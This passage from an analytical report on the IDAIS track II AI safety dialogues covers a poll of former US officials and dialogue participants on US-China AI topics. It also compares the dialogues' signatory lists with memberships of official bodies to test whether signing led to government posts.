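Kimmel, now a fellow at the research centre GovAI, tested whether people from official and unofficial talks think alike. Before the September summit, Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in track II talks or AI safety. Each rated 12 possible topics for an official dialogue on AI safety from 1 to 5, both for feasibility, meaning the chance that governments could make real progress, and for value in reducing serious risks.

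Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but they disagreed about whether it would work. The former officials rated only two of the 12 topics as more than 50 per cent feasible: nuclear risk, on which the governments already had an agreement, and using new models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and considered the topics more urgent.

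When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics ranked highest: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; dangers from non-state actors; and a return to nuclear risk. Three concern weapons or misuse by third parties, so they require little restraint from either government. The more ambitious ideas in the IDAIS statements, such as a compact on delayed release, would require more.

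Thirteen people are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Kimmel found them through personal connections and referrals. Selection could also explain much of the gap, since people who think talks with China are hopeless seldom join unofficial ones, while officials have had to attend talks they did not choose. Some topics came from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, whose first author, Saad Siddiqui, works for the Safe AI Forum, the organiser of IDAIS. The officials were therefore partly rating the other group's agenda. The division into two groups also suits IDAIS better than the Brookings dialogue, since Hass or Kahl could have answered as a member of either group.

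The officials do have reasons for their pessimism. Kimmel recalls that China suspended several dialogues after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan in 2022, and that the two countries' 2015 agreement against stealing trade secrets by hacking proved unenforceable because it depended on proving intent. Scientists may underestimate such difficulties after three days of discussing red lines with Chinese colleagues, though negotiators who remember past failures may also overlook what the scientists have already settled. Kimmel wants governments to ask outside experts for written comments before each round, as Washington did in 2026 about tariffs, and to keep in closer contact with the unofficial dialogues. Scientists could then contribute to the talks without being appointed to them, even if a government distrusted their optimism.

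## The membership lists compared, as of December 2026

Fifty-eight people signed at least one of the first four IDAIS statements, between October 2023 and July 2025. Fifteen of them have held an official post, and 14 of the 15 had one before they first signed. The exception is Kwok-Yan Lam, whose research centre became Singapore's AI safety institute two months after he signed in Beijing.

An official post here means a job or a named committee seat in a government, a parliament, a court, or an organisation of states such as the UN or the OECD. Seats on committees that write official standards count, as do jobs at CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research academy. University chairs and jobs at state-funded laboratories do not count, because almost every Chinese signatory would then qualify. Writers and senior advisers on the Report, whom Bengio chose himself, do not count either.

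### Matching the names

IDAIS lists 19 signatories for Ditchley Park, the first meeting, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the same 19 names for Ditchley Park. The counts leave out the 2026 London meeting because Tsinghua IIIS names only the four conveners among those who signed there.

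The same person can appear as Xin Chen on one list and Chen Xin on another, and three signatories share the surname Zhang. Comparing employers and names in Chinese characters is enough to identify the person in most such cases. Four people have no job title on the lists: Fu Ying, Benjamin Prud'homme, Dan Baer and Maria Eitel. Baer is most likely Daniel Baer, a former American ambassador at the Carnegie Endowment, whose president, Cuéllar, also first signed in Venice. Eitel is harder to identify, and the comparison below treats her as having no known post.

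Job titles are less reliable than names. IDAIS updates titles after its meetings, as it did with Bengio's and Lam's. Its 2024 lists therefore call Hinton a Nobel laureate, although he won the prize in October that year, after both meetings. In 2023 CHAI listed Gillian Hadfield at the University of Toronto and Elizabeth Seger at the Centre for the Governance of AI, while IDAIS now lists them at Johns Hopkins and Demos. Some titles were wrong even when the meetings took place. IDAIS lists Karine Perset, an OECD official, as a professor at MIT, probably because it copied a line from the entry above hers, and it still lists Cuéllar as director of a Stanford institute that he left in 2015.

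A signature is also weak evidence of how much someone took part. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), FAR.AI's account of the Venice meeting, former heads of state came only for the second half, after the scientists had written the statement. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed it but probably did not help write it.

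### Signatories on each official body

| Body | People listed | IDAIS signatories | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body, 2023 | 39 | 1 | Zeng |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | 40 | 1 | Bengio |
| The Report, May 2024 | 75 | 7 | Bengio, Felten, Russell, Song, Yao, Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang |
| The Report, January 2025 | 96 | 9 | The same seven, Hinton, Seger |
| The Report, February 2026 | 93 | 8 | Bengio, Felten, Hinton, Russell, Seger, Yao, Zeng, Ya-Qin Zhang |
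| Leaders and senior scientists of seven institutes outside China | 17 | 1 | Lam |
| People whom Singer and colleagues named as builders of CnAISDA | 4 | 4 | Fu, Xue, Yao, Zeng |

The last row covers four people Singer and colleagues picked out as important, not the association's full membership, so four out of four does not mean that every member is a signatory.

The February 2026 figure comes from the citation that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recommend at the back of the Report. Unlike the contributor page, the citation lists the government nominees, and Zeng was still among them. It also lists Felten, who is missing from the contributor page, perhaps because he left late in the work.

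People who had signed an IDAIS statement made up about 9 per cent of the contributors to each of the Report's three editions. The number of signatories rose from 32 when the interim edition came out in May 2024 to 58 by the time the 2026 edition was in preparation. If the dialogues had been a source of recruits for the Report, the signatories' share of contributors would probably have grown.

The Report has closer ties to the UN advisory body than the dialogues do. Six of the 39 people on the UN's list also contributed to the interim edition that Bengio chaired: Zeng, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, and the academics Andreas Krause, Alondra Nelson and Marietje Schaake. Of the six, only Zeng has signed an IDAIS statement. Paul Christiano, who had not signed one either, was a senior adviser to the interim edition before the US institute hired him.

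Singapore and the OECD could each have nominated a signatory to the Report's panel, which advises Bengio, but chose someone else. Lam and Ong Chen Hui had both signed by September 2024, but in July 2025 Singapore's nominee was still Denise Wong, who works at IMDA, the same agency as Ong. The OECD nominated two of Perset's senior colleagues, one after the other. Neither choice is surprising, because governments tend to nominate whoever is responsible for the subject, whether or not that person has been to a dialogue.

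### Fifteen signatories with official posts

| Signatory | First statement | Earliest official post found | Official posts gained after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | October 2023 | Canada's Advisory Council on AI, 2019 | Chair of the Report, 2023; working group chair for the EU code, 2024; chair of a Canadian advisory group, 2025; co-chair of the UN scientific panel, 2026 |
| Zeng Yi | October 2023 | China's committee on AI governance, 2019 | UN advisory body, 2023; China's nominee to the Report, 2024 |
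| Ed Felten | October 2023 | Chief technologist, US Federal Trade Commission, 2011 | None found |
| Sana Khareghani | October 2023 | UK Government Office for AI, before 2023 | None found |
| Karine Perset | October 2023 | OECD, before 2023 | None found |
| Fu Ying | March 2024 | Chinese diplomat from the late 1970s | None found |
| Xue Lan | March 2024 | Chair of China's committee on AI governance, 2019 | None found |
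| Kwok-Yan Lam | March 2024 | Head of Singapore's AI safety institute, 2024 | The same post |
| Mary Robinson | September 2024 | Irish senator, 1969 | None found |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | September 2024 | US Treasury Department, late 1990s | California's working group on AI, 2024 |
| Dan Baer | September 2024 | US State Department, 2009 | None found |
| Sebastian Hallensleben | September 2024 | Chair of the European committee on AI standards, 2021 | None found |
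| Ong Chen Hui | September 2024 | IMDA, Singapore, by 2021 | None found |
| Wei Kai | July 2025 | CAICT, by 2025 | Vice-chair of China's AI safety standards group, 2026 |
| Hu Naying | July 2025 | CAICT, by 2025 | None found |

Five people gained an official post after signing. The table favors the dialogues by counting Zeng's seat on the UN advisory body, for which nominations closed before the first dialogue meeting, and Lam's new title for a job he already had. But it omits informal influence, such as Xue and Fu's part in creating CnAISDA.

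### Who gained new posts

If the dialogues led to official posts, some people who had never held one should have gained one after signing. The comparison that tests this excludes five signatories who have worked for the organisers: Fynn Heide, Conor McGurk, Saad Siddiqui and Isabella Duan of the Safe AI Forum, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. Of the other 53, 14 held an official post before their first statement and 39 had no publicly known post before then.

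| Before the first statement | Signatories | Gained an official post | Gained an official post, or a role on the Report or in building CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had held an official post | 14 | 4 (29%) | 7 (50%) |
| No official post known | 39 | 1 (3%) | 7 (18%) |

Bengio, Zeng, Cuéllar and Wei had held a post before, and Lam had not. If chance alone had spread the five new posts among the 53 people, the 14 who had held one before would have received about 1.3 of them on average, and four or more only about once in 70 tries.

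That figure depends heavily on one or two doubtful cases, which can make the evidence look strong or rather weak. Wei and Hu work for CAICT, which is part of a ministry's apparatus but also a research institute. Treating it as a laboratory moves both out of the group with earlier posts. The result is then 3 of 12 against 2 of 41, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 14 tries. Moving Lam into that group instead, on the view that he already ran a national centre, gives 5 of 15 against none of 38, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand tries. The people with earlier posts have the higher rate each time.

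The right-hand column adds the people Bengio chose for the Report and the builders of CnAISDA. The gap between the two groups shrinks to less than threefold, because six people without an earlier post worked on the Report: Hinton, Russell, Seger, Song, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Yao also helped to build CnAISDA. Scientists who have never worked for a government evidently have a better chance of being chosen when a colleague makes the choice.

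The later signatories have also had less time to gain a post. Those who first signed in Shanghai have had about 16 months. Restricting the comparison to the first meeting removes this problem but leaves only 17 people. Five had already held an official post, and two of those five gained another. None of the other 12 gained one.

Signing more statements did not help people much in gaining official posts. Twelve of the 53 signed at least three, and of those twelve only Bengio and Zeng gained an official post afterwards. Both had held others before. Hadfield signed all four statements and has no publicly known official post, while Cuéllar joined the California working group three weeks after first signing.

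Missing information probably affects the Chinese scientists most. Ministries in Beijing have many expert committees, and English-language biographies seldom mention seats on them. If three of the 39 had held such a seat without outsiders noticing, the result would be much the same, at 4 of 17 against 1 of 36.

A more serious limit is that the table includes only people who signed a statement. Among them, earlier official work appears to be a good predictor of later official work, but without data on equally qualified people who stayed away, it is unclear whether signatories were more likely to get official posts. The dialogues might have raised every participant's chances a little, or helped only those whom governments already knew.

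### Officials who joined the dialogues

Many more signatories brought an official post to the dialogues than found one afterwards. Felten, Khareghani, Perset and Robinson are clear examples.

Felten was still a member of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, when he went to Ditchley Park. President Trump dismissed him from the board in January 2025. The seat was part-time and did not cover AI safety, so he could reasonably sign in a personal capacity. But the statement lists him as a Princeton professor, and readers who saw only the job titles would not know that the first dialogue included a member of a federal agency.

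Khareghani had headed the UK Government Office for AI and moved to King's College London before the first meeting. She knew how the government worked on AI just as it was preparing the Bletchley summit, but it does not seem to have offered her a new post.

Perset was a serving OECD official, but the original statement lists her name without a title or employer. The signatories asked governments to track AI incidents, and she may have brought that idea to the meeting from her office. Her team was then building a public monitor of AI incidents, which the OECD launched a few weeks later. The idea was common in the field, though, so other participants could easily have proposed it.

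Robinson was 80 when she signed the statement in Venice and had already been president of Ireland and UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, so she had little need of a new post. There was good reason to invite her, because her name made it easier for other politicians to take the statement seriously.

Ong, Perset, Felten, Wei and Hu all held a public job or seat when they first signed.

### The Science paper and the Singapore committee

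*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the *Science* version of Bengio's October 2023 paper, has 25 authors. They include the same nine IDAIS signatories as the original: Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Song, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue, Hadfield, Russell and Gao Qiqi, a Chinese scholar of international relations. Hinton, Xue and Gao were Bengio's co-authors before they signed any IDAIS statement. Hinton and Xue first signed one five months after the original paper came out, and Gao did so 21 months after it.

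Unlike the signatory lists, the author list includes people who never signed, so it also allows a comparison between the two groups. Leaving out Bengio, eight authors have signed and 16 have not. Five of the eight were senior advisers to the 2025 edition that Bengio chaired. None of the 16 were, although one of them, Sören Mindermann, was its scientific lead. Writing a paper with Bengio was evidently not enough to become a senior adviser, and the comparison is the best evidence in any of the lists that the dialogues mattered.

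Other facts weaken it. Russell, Yao and Zhang convened the first dialogue with Bengio, so they were already working with him before it met. The Report also needed advisers from China, and all four of the paper's authors who worked there have signed a statement. Some of the 16 were poor candidates for other reasons. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman died in March 2024, Yuval Noah Harari is a historian, and Anca Dragan had joined Google DeepMind, when Bengio kept companies out of the interim edition. That leaves Song and Hinton as advisers the dialogues might have brought in. Hinton had known Bengio for decades, so only Song is at all likely to owe her place partly to Ditchley Park, and her standing as a leading expert on computer security could also explain it.

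Authors who did not sign also found official work. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, helped the British taskforce plan its research before the Bletchley summit.

*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) sets out research priorities for AI safety that came from a conference in Singapore. The eight experts who planned the conference form a third list, and six of them had signed IDAIS statements: Bengio, Russell, Song, Tegmark, Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang. The other two were Tegan Maharaj of Mila, who co-wrote the *Science* paper, and Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, where Lam also works.

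This makes it hard to credit any one meeting with what followed. Xue, for example, wrote with Bengio in 2023, signed in Beijing in 2024, helped launch CnAISDA in February 2025 and helped plan the Singapore conference that spring. He could have heard the case for an international red line on any of these occasions, or from Zeng on their ministry committee in 2019.

### Signatories without a post

Apart from the organisers' staff, 31 signatories have no known official post and no role on the Report. Thirteen work at universities, seven at companies, and six at the Beijing Academy of AI or the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Four run non-profits or think tanks, and the remaining signatory is Eitel.

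Working for a company seems to be a disadvantage. The seven work for Anthropic and Chinese firms including Zhipu, ByteDance and StepFun, and a government that appointed one of them could face complaints of favouritism. Company employees can still get official posts, since the UN advisory body included senior executives of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but those executives were better known abroad than most of the seven.

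Career stage matters too. Xin Chen, a doctoral student in Zurich, signed in 2023, 2024 and 2025, as often as Zeng. Several others were assistant professors. Nobody would expect a government to put people this junior in charge of an institute, although some may be good candidates in ten years.

Fame alone is not enough to gain an official post. Hinton has a Nobel Prize and Russell wrote a standard textbook on AI, but neither seems to have gained a government post since signing, and they may not want one. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and a government job would restrict him again. Tegmark has campaigned for a pause in AI development, which could make him an awkward adviser, though Bengio signed the same open letter calling for a pause and has since held several posts.

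The five people who gained posts already knew how to produce a document or manage a programme for a public body. Many of the others lack that experience, and a few days at a dialogue is unlikely to provide it.

A signatory can still have influence without a post. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes Ya-Qin Zhang, who has no post, as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies and regulations. Zhang is a convener and named no law or policy there. A more modest example that is easier to check is ITU's 2025 report, which cites the Ditchley Park and Beijing statements although none of the 58 signatories is known to hold a post at the agency.
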